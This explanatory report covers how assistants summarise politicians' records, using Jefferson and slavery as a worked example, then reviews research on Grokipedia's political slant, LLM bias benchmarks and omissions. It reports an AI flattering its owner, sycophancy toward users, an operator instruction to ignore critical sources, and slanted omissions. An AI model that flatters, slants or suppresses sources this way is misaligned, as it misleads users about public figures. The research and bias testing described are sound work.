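> **Thomas Jefferson claimed to hate slavery, but he never meant it.** He enslaved more than 600 people, sold more than 110 and formally freed seven. He wrote that a woman who had a child every two years was more profitable than the best man on the farm. When a younger Virginian asked him to lead a campaign for emancipation, he **made excuses**. **His antislavery writing was a pose that protected his reputation.**

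The third attributes the statements, dates the actions and leaves the inference open:

> **Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery in writing for decades, but he enslaved more than 600 people and formally freed seven.** In *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), he hoped for "a total emancipation" and proposed sending freed people elsewhere. He also argued that Black people were inferior to whites in reason, though he called this "a suspicion only". In 1784 he proposed barring slavery from new western states, and Congress narrowly rejected the idea; **by 1820 he favoured letting slavery spread west**. As president he signed the 1807 ban on importing enslaved people. He sold more than 110 people, mainly for financial reasons. **In 1814 he gave the law and enslaved people's welfare as reasons for not freeing them. He also profited from their work, and the documents don't settle which reason mattered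 most.**

Respectable writers have written something like the first version. Cohen (1969), in *Thomas Jefferson and the Problem of Slavery*, complained that several biographers had described Jefferson's antislavery opinions "in glowing terms" without addressing how they contradicted his role as a plantation owner. Bold type can't mark the worst fault of the first version, which is that it gives no hint that Jefferson owned slaves.

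The second version contains facts that any good answer needs, but it leaves out the 1784 proposal and the 1807 law. It also presents a guess about Jefferson's motives as fact. Critics can make a strong case without doing this. HistoryNet, a history site, uses Monticello's records to argue that Jefferson set out to reshape slavery and make it respectable in the new republic. An assistant could report that argument and attribute it to HistoryNet.

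The third version still sounds more critical than admiring. It should, because seven people out of more than 600 is about 1%, and softening that figure to land midway between the other two versions would be false balance.

### Reporting verbs

Journalism textbooks have long warned about the verbs in the first two versions. Oxford University Press's *Verbs to Avoid for Attribution* recommends "said" because it is neutral. "Claimed" casts doubt on the speaker, and "admitted" suggests a confession. The guide also tells reporters not to write that a source "believes" or "wants" something, since they know only what the source has told them.

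| Draft | Problem | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson claimed that slavery was a crime | Hints that he was lying | Jefferson called slavery a crime |
| He admitted that slavery was a crime | Sounds like a confession | He wrote in 1786 that slavery was a crime |
| He knew slavery was wrong | Reads his mind | He wrote that slavery was wrong |
| He ended the slave trade | Gives him Congress's part, and hides sales within the country | He signed the 1807 ban on importing enslaved people |
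| He supported a ban on slavery in the West | Could mean a speech, a vote or a bill | He wrote a clause in 1784 that would have banned it |

The third draft in the table comes from Monticello's FAQs. It is a reasonable inference, because Jefferson condemned slavery to different correspondents over several decades, which is better evidence of belief than most politicians leave. In many answers, "he believed slavery was wrong" would do no harm. Here, though, readers disagree about whether he was sincere. "Believed" would imply that he was and "claimed" that he wasn't, so "wrote" is the more neutral verb.

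An assistant should use "voted" only when the person cast a vote. Presidents don't vote on bills, so Jefferson "signed" the federal import ban. "Introduced", "drafted" and "wrote" also describe different acts, and sometimes the evidence for one of them is the person's own word. Virginia banned the import of enslaved people in 1778, and Jefferson wrote in 1821 that he was the author of the bill. He wasn't present when the Assembly finally approved it, according to Liberty Fund (2025), an educational foundation. An assistant can write "Jefferson later wrote that he was the author" so that readers know where the claim comes from.

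Lawyers' words need extra care because lawyers speak for their clients. According to Liberty Fund, Jefferson argued in a 1770 lawsuit that everyone is "born free" under natural law. An answer that cites this argument should mention that he made it in court. An answer about a senator who used to be a defence lawyer should do the same with her court arguments, whether they now make her look good or bad.

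A verb can also misstate how certain the person was. "Jefferson suspected that Black people were inferior" keeps his hedge, but he had just asserted the point for pages without one. "He believed Black people were inferior" drops the hedge. The third version therefore says he "argued" it and then quotes his phrase "a suspicion only".

### Labels and dates

An assistant that calls someone a "longtime advocate" is making a claim about every year the label covers. Such claims are easy to get wrong, and even Monticello's own pages on Thomas Jefferson conflict. *Thomas Jefferson's Attitudes Toward Slavery* calls him "publicly a consistent opponent" of slavery throughout his life, whereas the museum's page on liberty and slavery describes him as "publicly silent" after 1785. Neither label quite fits, because he condemned the slave import trade in a message to Congress in 1806 but declined to campaign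 against slavery in 1814 and later favoured its spread into the West.

"Slaveholder" is a good label for a man who indisputably held slaves throughout his adult life. An assistant can test a label by asking what the person did to earn it early, midway and late in the period it covers. If the assistant finds nothing for one of those stages, it should replace the label with dated facts. For example, "longtime advocate for tenants" might become "sponsored two tenants' bills, in 2011 and 2013".

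Dates also keep a change of position from being hidden or looking like a contradiction. "Jefferson opposed slavery's expansion" is a fair summary of his position in 1784, but it is false for 1820. Since both positions concern slavery in the West, the third version puts them in one sentence, each with its year. The reader can see that 36 years passed and may conclude that he changed his mind or lost his nerve.

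### Order, "but" and placement

Two sentences about Jefferson can contain much the same facts and leave different impressions. A sentence in *Jefferson's Failed Anti-Slavery Proviso of 1784* (Merkel, 2008) begins with "Despite his severe racism" and his personal commitments to slavery, then credits him with "profoundly significant contributions" to antislavery constitutional thought. A sentence in Monticello's FAQs begins with his written view that slavery was evil and ends by saying he "never freed the vast majority" of those he enslaved. Each sentence puts its main point last, and the other fact reads as a concession.

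Merkel's order suits an article about the 1784 clause. Monticello's order is better for a general question about Jefferson and slavery, because Jefferson's conduct affected hundreds of people for sixty years and the clause failed. If an assistant can't decide which fact deserves the emphasis, it can give each its own plain sentence, but it still has to choose which comes first.

"But" implies that the second fact undercuts the first, so the pair should pass the tests for a contradiction. "He wrote that slavery was a crime, but he formally freed seven of the more than 600 people he enslaved" passes. "He signed the import ban but kept enslaving people" is weaker because the ban covered only people brought from abroad, so he wasn't breaking it. Two sentences without "but" would report the same facts without suggesting that he was. "Only" implies a similar contrast in "freed only seven", and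 the number is striking enough without it.

An assistant also has to choose between putting each action next to the statement it relates to and collecting the actions in a final paragraph. Collecting them at the end lets the reader take in the person's whole position first, which helps when the position is complicated. But some readers stop early, and search engines may show only the first lines, so the actions may go unread. Putting each action right after the matching statement avoids this, but it can make the answer sound adversarial.

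A short answer usually works best when it puts the most important contrary fact in the first sentence or two, then places the other actions next to statements on the same narrow issue, as the third version does. A long answer can have a separate section on conduct if the opening has already given the main fact. A closing line such as "However, his record was more complex" is a poor substitute for either arrangement.

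### Cutting it to two sentences

The third version is too long for a search summary or a spoken reply. To shorten it, an assistant should first find the main contrary fact by deleting each one in turn and asking which loss would change the reader's impression most. Without the sales, Jefferson still looks like a man who condemned slavery and practised it. Without the number he enslaved and the number he freed, he looks like an abolitionist. Those numbers have to stay, and the quotations and most of the dates can go:

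> Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery in writing for decades, and as president he signed the 1807 ban on importing enslaved people. But he enslaved more than 600 people, formally freed seven, and wanted freed people to leave the country.

The last clause keeps part of Jefferson's stated position that readers often don't expect. This version omits the 1784 clause, his argument about racial inferiority and his reasons for not freeing people. These omissions matter, but a user can ask about them. If there is room for only one sentence, "Jefferson condemned slavery in writing for decades while enslaving more than 600 people, of whom he formally freed seven" still gives the main fact.

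Short summaries usually go wrong when an adjective replaces a fact. A reader couldn't tell from "Jefferson opposed slavery, though his personal record was complicated" even roughly how many people he owned. "Controversial", "mixed" and "nuanced" cause the same problem in summaries of living politicians.

### When there is no record

Suppose the user asks whether Jefferson beat the people he enslaved. Monticello has found no document that shows him doing it, but he did order physical punishment. The answer should include both facts:

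> No known document shows Jefferson personally beating anyone he enslaved. He did order physical punishment, and his overseers whipped people.

An assistant that writes "Jefferson never beat anyone" would be treating a lack of records as proof that he didn't. The lack of records is also weak evidence of kindness, since most slaveholders left beatings to overseers.

Historians have searched Jefferson's papers for generations, so "no known document" is justified. An assistant that has run a few searches on a city council candidate knows much less, and should say where it looked:

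> Her campaign site says she supports rent control. She has never held office, and I found no action by her on the issue in local news or the city's lobbying register.

With this wording, the assistant avoids blaming her for having no record. "She has yet to act on rent control" would imply blame because it suggests that she has had the chance.

### When the record agrees with the words

On the import trade, Jefferson's conduct matched his statements. In his annual message of December 1806, he urged Congress to end American participation in these "violations of human rights", and he signed the ban the following March. The Constitution had prevented Congress from banning the trade before 1808, as DocsTeach's *Act Prohibiting the Importation of Slaves* explains. If a user asks about this trade, the answer can be short:

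> Jefferson opposed importing enslaved people and acted on it. He asked Congress for a ban in December 1806 and signed one in March 1807. It took effect on 1 January 1808, the earliest date the Constitution allowed.

An assistant shouldn't add a "but" here just because it is used to looking for contradictions. Readers need to know when a person's conduct matched their words as much as they need to know about broken promises. The one risk is that a user who wrote "slave trade" may also mean sales within the United States, which the law didn't ban. The answer to that user should add that Jefferson himself sold more than 110 people.

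### When the user wants only quotations

A user who asks for Jefferson's own words and nothing else should get them without a paragraph on Monticello's plantation. The assistant still has to choose the quotations, and a bad choice can mislead as much as the first version did. Visitors to the Jefferson Memorial in Washington can read a real example. One of its panels runs together passages from five documents, as the National Park Service's *Quotations* acknowledges. It includes his prediction that "these people are to be free" and follows it with a call for a law to educate the common people. Monticello's *Quotations on the Jefferson Memorial* prints the originals, and in his draft autobiography the next sentence is about something else:

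> "the two races, equally free, cannot live in the same government"

An assistant should take each quotation from a single document, give its date, mark any cut, and read the next sentence before deciding where to end the quotation. It should also check quotations from secondary sources against the original. Monticello's page on Jefferson's attitudes cites "as incapable as children" as part of his belief in racial inferiority. In the letter to Coles, where the phrase appears, Jefferson blamed that incapacity on being raised in slavery and thought it would "probably" affect men of any colour. Harsher words about race in the same letter would have supported Monticello's point better.

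The quotations should cover the range of what Jefferson wrote. In 1809 he told Henri Grégoire, a French abolitionist, that he wished to see "a complete refutation" of his own doubts about Black people's abilities. Quoted alone, this makes him sound ready to change his mind. An assistant could put it beside his 1814 remark to Coles that mixing the races "produces a degradation". His 1820 comment on the profit from enslaved women's children also belongs in the list, since it is in his own words. Users who want to choose for themselves can find a larger collection in Monticello's *Quotations on Slavery*.

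## How answers drift into praise or accusation

A language model can write a one-sided portrait of a politician even when nobody asks for one. The portrait may move toward the praise and self-description of the person's supporters, which is called hagiographic drift, or toward opponents' complaints. The best evidence comes from Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI's model Grok writes, because anyone can compare its biographies with Wikipedia's articles on the same people, while a chatbot's answers are private.

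Grokipedia launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) reports that AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026. Its wording therefore also reaches people who never visit the site. Users can suggest corrections, but xAI stopped reviewing them around April 2026.

### One sentence about Mike DeWine

In April 2019 Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law that bans abortion once cardiac activity is detectable in the embryo. Wikipedia's sentence gives the date, the bill's nickname and what it prohibits. Grokipedia's gives the same facts but opens with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Koch and Posztos used Political DEBATE, a program that classifies political text, to estimate the probability that the author of each sentence supports conservatives. The result was 0.000005 for Wikipedia's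 sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's.

The label may well be accurate, since DeWine, as a U.S. senator, sponsored the Senate version of the Unborn Victims of Violence Act, which became law in 2004. But Grokipedia's sentence includes no earlier bill or vote to support "longstanding", and "pro-life" is the movement's own name for itself. Grokipedia presents as fact a description that DeWine's supporters would use.

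The two sentences also show a weakness in the classifier. Both use "fetal heartbeat", the term the law's supporters chose, yet the classifier rated Wikipedia's version as almost certainly not written by a conservative. The rating was apparently based on the label on DeWine and not on the loaded term in the description of the law.

### The political spectrum, stretched

To find out whether DeWine's case was typical, Koch and Posztos split whole biographies into sentences. For each sentence, the classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's "lean" is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. The shift is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's, so it is positive if Grokipedia's version sounds more conservative.

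In February 2026, 89% of the 572 Republican biographies shifted to the right, by an average of 0.126. DeWine's went from 0.056 to 0.182, a shift close to the Republican average. Among the 590 Democratic biographies, 53% shifted to the right and the average shift was 0.001. Across all 98,013 people the researchers could match on both sites, most of whom have nothing to do with U.S. politics, the average shift was only 0.002. Grok's general writing style therefore doesn't make everyone sound conservative.

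Democrats' biographies became more political in both directions. The probability of a conservative author rose by 0.044 and that of a liberal author by 0.043, so the average barely changed. Republicans' biographies became more one-sided, as the probability of a conservative author rose by 0.129 and that of a liberal author by only 0.002.

Koch and Posztos collected the biographies again on 8 November, five days after the midterm elections, and added 452 politicians for a total of 1,614. xAI had apparently rewritten part of Grokipedia in March, but the average shifts for the original politicians were almost the same as before, at 0.125 for Republicans and 0.000 for Democrats.

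For the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, the researchers compared lean with DW-NOMINATE, the left-right score based on roll-call votes. Lean rose by 0.437 per unit of the score on Grokipedia and by 0.210 on Wikipedia, so the same step from liberal to conservative changed Grokipedia's lean about twice as much. The fitted line for the shift is 0.067 plus 0.227 times the politician's score, which gives these predictions:

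| Politician's score | Predicted shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia |
|---|---|
| −0.6 (very liberal) | 0.07 to the left |
| −0.3 | None |
| 0 | 0.07 to the right |
| 0.3 | 0.14 to the right |
| 0.6 (very conservative) | 0.20 to the right |

This explains why Democrats as a group seemed not to move. The most liberal shifted left, the more moderate shifted right, and the line crosses zero in between. The stretching is not perfectly even, because a politician in the middle still shifts somewhat to the right. The ratio of about two held for the 488 current members of Congress, within each party, and in the third of cases where the two articles were closest in length.

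Grokipedia's owner, Elon Musk, has spent heavily on Republican candidates, so readers might suspect that it favours the ones he backed. Koch and Posztos compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's America PAC had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The first group shifted by 0.172 and the second by 0.156, a difference well within the margin of error. With only 58 politicians, the comparison can rule out a large advantage for Musk's candidates but not a small one.

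The researchers suggest instead that the model may write about each politician the way that politician's supporters would. DeWine's biography would then sound as if an Ohio conservative had written it, and a progressive's biography as if a progressive had. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Their method also can't separate taking sides from describing positions, as they acknowledge. A sentence such as "She voted for every bill to expand abortion rights" is a plain report, but the classifier may still attribute it to a liberal writer. Wikipedia's slope of 0.210 shows that described positions affect the classifier's output. If Grokipedia spends a larger share of each biography on policy, its slope would be steeper even if its biographies contained no praise. Matching articles by length doesn't rule this out, because articles of the same length can differ in how much they cover policy.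 People would have to read and label the sentences to settle the question.

### Where other Grokipedia studies agree and conflict

A biography can sound conservative without favouring its subject. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) measured favouritism more directly by having four AI models (versions of Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) rate pairs of articles about 1,394 government members from around the world. The scale ran from "strongly biased against" the subject to "strongly biased in favor". The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased, and the bias on both sites was more often favourable than hostile. Even Grok rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia.

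Membership in a party with right-wing economic policies was the best predictor of a favourable portrait on Grokipedia. Politicians from parties that support equality for LGBT people got less favourable portraits than other politicians on Grokipedia, but more favourable ones on Wikipedia. Nine measures of party ideology together explained 22% of the variation in how favourably portraits were rated on Grokipedia and 6% on Wikipedia.

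These results agree with Koch and Posztos about conservatives, but they don't support the idea that Grok describes every politician as their supporters would. If it did, it should describe socially liberal politicians favorably too. The studies could be reconciled if Grokipedia describes liberals' positions at greater length and then adds their opponents' criticism, which would explain why Democrats' biographies sounded both more liberal and more conservative. But the samples differ, since Vlahos and colleagues covered many countries and gave each politician their party's scores.

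The four judges gave the same rating only 24% of the time. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. Nobody has checked their ratings against those of human readers. Every judge agreed on the direction of the difference between the encyclopedias, so the direction is more trustworthy than the percentages.

For their paper *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) used a language model to count sentences of praise and sentences about controversy in the opening sections of the two sites' articles. On U.S. politics, the sites' scores were moderately correlated, but Grokipedia's openings on Donald Trump, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth had more praise and less controversy than Wikipedia's.

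The hostile examples come from *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), which looked closely at two politicians whose Grokipedia articles differed greatly from Wikipedia's. The introduction to the article on Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Seattle, says she "has faced notable controversies" and mentions her description of Israel as a "racist state" in 2023. A fair introduction that included this remark would also need her clarification the next day that she did not believe the idea of Israel as a nation was racist. The article on Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, describes criticism of his record on child sexual exploitation cases when he was the country's chief prosecutor, including an accusation that Musk had also made.

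All four of the politicians with extra praise are Republicans, and the two with extra accusations are on the left. But the researchers chose them because they were unusual, and Triedman and Mantzarlis call their evidence anecdotal. Both studies used Grokipedia's first version, from the autumn of 2025. The biographies that Vlahos and colleagues examined later shrank from an average of about 15,500 words to 6,500, so some of the extra praise and accusations may be gone.

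In *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?*, Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues (2026) found mostly left-leaning language in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, which seems to contradict all this, but Grokipedia was further right on every topic. They studied articles on six contested issues, such as abortion and gun control, not biographies. Their classifier was trained on newspaper articles, and it labelled a sentence about the deaths in the Sandy Hook school shooting and the resulting calls for federal action as left-leaning, though a conservative could have written it. The comparison between the two sites is therefore more reliable than the claim that either leans left.

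### Warmer words for the left

Before Grokipedia, most research on how AI describes politicians found a tilt in the opposite direction. In 2024, Buyl and colleagues used models made in several countries to generate about 300,000 descriptions of 3,991 well-known people. Their paper, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, reported that how favorably a model described a political figure varied with where its developer was based and the language of the question.

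*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) asked 18 models, in separate questions, what Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies were on 45 topics, what good they did and what harm they did. The models refused 35.6% of the questions about harm from Biden's policies and 16.9% of those about harm from Trump's. They refused questions about benefits more often for Trump (21.0%) than for Biden (15.8%). Their answers on benefits averaged 170 words for Biden and 147 for Trump.

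The answers about Biden's policies also used more positive words, but this is weaker evidence because Potter and colleagues scored the words with a dictionary. A summary of a candidate who talks mostly about crime will score lower than a summary of one who talks mostly about health care, even if both are fair. The refusal rates are stronger evidence because the questions about the two men had the same form.

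*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) extended the comparison to 290 public figures, including presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices, journalists and leaders of other Western countries. Rozado gave 20 conversational models 15 neutral requests about each person, such as asking for the most important facts about that person. GPT-4o mini then marked each answer as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1) toward the person. On average, the models were more positive about figures on the left than about those on the right, and their tone varied more for figures on the right.

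This asymmetry is good evidence that the tone differed, but not that the difference was unfair. If more of the right-wing figures in the list had faced convictions or scandals, accurate answers about them would also be more negative. Rozado didn't match people by their conduct, which would be difficult for 290 careers. His results do show how easily further training can change the tone. He included two experimental models, one trained further on left-wing text and the other on right-wing text, and each described figures from the side whose text it was trained on more favorably.

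The findings also go out of date quickly, because evidence about one version of a model is a poor guide to the next. In Rozado's combined ranking, which included three other measures, an early version of Grok was the second least biased conversational model and leaned moderately left. By the spring of 2026, an encyclopedia written by a later version of Grok favoured politicians on the economic right.

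### Accusations and praise that go missing

An answer can also flatter or harm someone by leaving things out. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) looked for omissions in descriptions of 2,371 political figures, most of them from Buyl's collection. Fourteen models wrote the descriptions in the six official languages of the United Nations, in response to "Tell me about" followed by a name.

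Another model checked whether each description presented the person as committing or fighting international crimes such as genocide, or as harming or advancing human rights or the UN's development goals. The researchers called the harmful items accusations and the helpful ones praise. They counted an omission when a model left out an item that at least 80% of the models with valid descriptions had mentioned.

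The models agreed on at least one accusation of a crime for 310 figures born in one group of developed countries. GPT-4o left out such an accusation for 9% of these figures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, YandexGPT (Russia) and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan (China) tended to omit more than other models. These three also wrote shorter answers, which may explain some of their omissions.

Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out items about them that other models mentioned. A user would notice a refusal but might not suspect that a fluent answer was incomplete. However, the Chinese results rest on very few people, because the models agreed on an accusation of a crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China.

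The baseline measures what models usually mention, which can differ from what the record contains. If every model leaves out a documented abuse, the method finds no omission. If 80% of the models repeat a false accusation, the method counts an omission against any model that correctly leaves it out. Most of the models were Western, so Noels and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated omissions by the non-Western models. The study is about grave matters such as war crimes, so it offers little evidence on whether assistants leave out a senator's votes.

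### What Grok wrote about Elon Musk

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. An assistant that follows such an instruction will lose the reporting it needs to compare the two men's statements with the facts, but its answer may still look complete. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

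That July, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before it answered questions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. This time, xAI said that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but was xAI's product, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. If this is right, nobody had told Grok to look up their views. xAI changed the system prompt to stop these searches.

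The most extreme episode came in November 2025, when Grok told users on X that Musk was fitter overall than the basketball player LeBron James and ranked him among the greatest minds in history. As evidence of his fitness, it cited his working weeks of 80 to 100 hours. This is a nearly pure case of hagiographic drift, because Grok used a story that Musk and his admirers tell about him to support a comparison he would obviously lose. Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into "saying absurdly positive things" about him, and many of the posts disappeared.

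Musk attributed Grok's praise of him to trick questions. Such questions can make a model say silly things, but some of these were simple comparisons between Musk and another person, so his explanation is incomplete at best. Reporters found no direction to praise him in Grok's published instructions. The cause may have been its training or something xAI hadn't published.

### What causes the drift

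At least five things could push an answer toward praise or accusation. Experiments clearly support three of them as causes of slanted answers in general: the mix of sources, a tendency to agree with the user, and instructions from the operator (the company that runs the assistant). The other two are a promotional writing style and caution about living people. No experiment has isolated the cause of the slant in Grokipedia.

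When Waight and colleagues trained a small model on Chinese state-coordinated news, its answers became more favourable to the government. Rozado's two experimental models are further evidence that slanted training text produces slanted answers. Search results matter too. In the Japanese election experiment, some models leaned less toward the Japanese Communist Party when search was turned off.

Grokipedia's sources are worse than Wikipedia's. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.5% of its articles cited at least one site that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's own articles. That test favors Wikipedia because it uses Wikipedia's own list, but Grokipedia's sources also scored lower on independent ratings of news sites. The gap in quality also appeared in articles about members of the U.S. Congress and the British Parliament.

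Right-leaning news sources may not explain the political shift in politicians' biographies. In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles. In the April 2026 revision, later published in PNAS, they found that Grokipedia's most heavily rewritten articles cited more right-leaning news outlets, but mainly in articles on history and religion and on literature and art. If these outlets were the main cause of the shift in politicians' biographies, articles on politics would probably stand out too.

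In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues showed that assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument when the user said they liked it. The same habit could lead an assistant to praise a senator to a fan and condemn the same senator to a critic. But agreement with the user isn't always the strongest influence. When Potter and colleagues had registered voters talk with three models about the 2024 election, the models favoured Biden whichever candidate the voter had supported at the start.

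A chatbot's answer written to please one user can become a source for an encyclopedia article. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations in Grokipedia to publicly shared conversations with Grok. In one of them, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, and Grok described its results as "some solid, some speculative". Grokipedia cited that chat in the first section of its article on Verhofstadt, for a sentence about a food contamination scandal. Readers would have to open the link to learn that the user had asked for dirt.

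Developers train base models further to write answers that people like, and a warm profile may please more readers than a dry one. Potter and colleagues found a larger difference in tone between answers about Biden and Trump in models with this later training than in their base models, and Rozado found a similar increase. This shows that something in the later training matters, although base models often write incoherently, which makes their tone hard to measure. A general taste for praise would not explain the difference, because it would help both parties equally.

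The best evidence that Grokipedia uses supporters' language comes from Koch and Posztos, who counted phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress. These phrases were more common in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, but they were not more common in its biographies of Democrats. This fits the DeWine sentence well, but it is still a correlation, because nobody outside xAI has changed the style instructions and had Grok rewrite the same biographies from the same facts.

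**Caution about living people.** No study here shows that caution about living people softens the answers a model gives, though a model that avoids damaging claims about them would produce kinder summaries of those with the most to hide. Noels and colleagues found that Gemini's default safety filters often made it return an error instead of an answer, but a refusal isn't praise. Caution also can't easily explain the stretching in Grokipedia, which was about as strong for current members of Congress as for the whole sample, which goes back to Andrew Jackson.

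**Operator instructions.** In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on X. Its developer, xAI, said it had run experiments to find which lines in Grok's instructions were responsible, and blamed lines that told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The second line is an instruction to agree with the user, so two of these causes, operator instructions and agreement with the user, can work together. Anthropic also found that a system prompt can substantially change Claude's answers on elections.

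Outsiders don't know what instructions Grok had when it wrote Grokipedia. The America PAC comparison makes it unlikely that Grokipedia strongly favored Musk's candidates, but an instruction to correct a supposed left-wing bias in Wikipedia could shift biographies without naming any candidate. When Vlahos and colleagues showed Grok the finished articles without saying how xAI had produced them, it rated Grokipedia's as less neutral than Wikipedia's. Grok could apparently detect some of the slant, so its instructions or sources when writing may have contributed more to the slant than an inability to recognize a neutral article.

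## What existing bias tests measure

It is hard to tell from one answer whether an assistant has treated a politician unfairly, because an unflattering answer may accurately describe an unflattering record. Many tests of political bias therefore change one thing in the input, such as the politician's name or the user's apparent political side, and check whether the output changes more than it should. With thousands of answers to score, testers usually use another language model, called a grader model, to score them.

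### Swapping the name

In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) replaced one politician's name with another's in news articles and left the rest unchanged. They used 157,648 articles from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They ran the original and altered versions through four summarization models, then counted certain words in the summaries, so they needed no grader. As a check, they also swapped in the names of Barack Obama and George W. Bush.

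The three models that write new sentences tended to name Trump less often than the other presidents in the same article. They also used the word "administration" less when the article was about Trump. Most of the models associated Biden with the title "Vice President" even in articles from 2021, when he was president. The differences were largest in articles that mentioned the politician many times.

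Zhou and Tan don't conclude that the summaries are anti-Trump, and the models' training data support their caution. Developers had tuned the models on news from 2007 to 2015. Biden was vice president for most of that period and Trump had held no office, so the models may simply have learned the two men's jobs at the time.

The method works best for events that could have involved either person, such as signing a bill or meeting a foreign leader, and badly for whole careers. If a tester puts Trump's name into an article about the Obama administration's leak prosecutions, the article describes events that never happened, and a different summary may be justified if the model's training data covered the real ones. All four models are also much older than today's assistants, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

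### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic changes the political side of the request instead of the name. It has reported bias results for its models since February 2025, and in November 2025 it published an automated version of the test, which works like this:

1. Anthropic writes two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. One pair, for example, is about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. There are 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, questions about evidence, and jokes.
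2. The model answers each request once, with no follow-up questions.
3. A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores the answers on three criteria.
4. Anthropic averages the scores, giving every pair equal weight.

The main score, even-handedness, measures whether both answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that defends one side in three full paragraphs and the other in bullet points would score low. The second score, opposing perspectives, measures how often answers acknowledge the other side, for instance in a sentence beginning with "however". The third is the share of requests the model refuses.

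In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers, compared with 31% for Llama 4. Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, Opus 4.1 refused 5%, and Grok 4 refused almost none.

Anthropic used a system prompt to instruct its own models to be even-handed, but it ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any system prompt. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 may therefore partly reflect those instructions, though Gemini ranked first without them.

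These results are out of date, because every company in the comparison has since released newer models. In the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic says the model performed similarly to earlier ones on prompts about "bias and integrity". That category sounds broader than political even-handedness. It would be unsurprising if the paired-prompt scores did stay level, since models that already score 95% have little room to improve.

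Testers could easily adapt the method to people by asking for the views of two senators from different parties. But none of the three scores measures whether an answer is accurate or complete. If the model repeats both senators' campaign pages and leaves out their voting records, the answers match and the pair should score well. Fair answers about two senators with very different records could score badly. A stock line such as "However, critics disagree" might also count toward the opposing-perspectives score without giving the reader any information.

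### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that varies how loaded the question is. The company wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, five for each: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged in each direction. On immigration, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded", and the charged liberal one refers to "racist border militarization".

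GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, graded each response on five axes. OpenAI wrote the axes for political questions in general. The examples here show how they might apply to an answer about a senator.

| Axis | What counts as bias | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint | Putting the user's phrase "crime wave" in scare quotes |
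| User escalation | Amplifying the user's political slant | The user calls her weak on crime, and the answer calls her a danger to the public |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | "Her vote was a mistake" |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasizing one legitimate viewpoint and omitting others | Giving only her critics' account of a disputed bill |
| Political refusal | Declining to answer without a good reason | Refusing to list her votes on abortion |

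Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The grader was so strict that even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. Among the older models, the worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and did worse on charged ones, and strongly liberal wording affected them more than strongly conservative wording. When bias appeared, it was usually personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation.

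OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Bias could still be common among political responses, because most people use ChatGPT for things like recipes and computer code. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare.

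This test works well for checking whether an assistant flatters its users. A version about people could use pairs such as "Why is she so good on rent?" and "Why is she so bad on rent?" But OpenAI excluded web search, saying that separate systems find and select the sources. For questions about current politicians, the search can cause the slant, as it partly did for some models in the Japanese election experiment.

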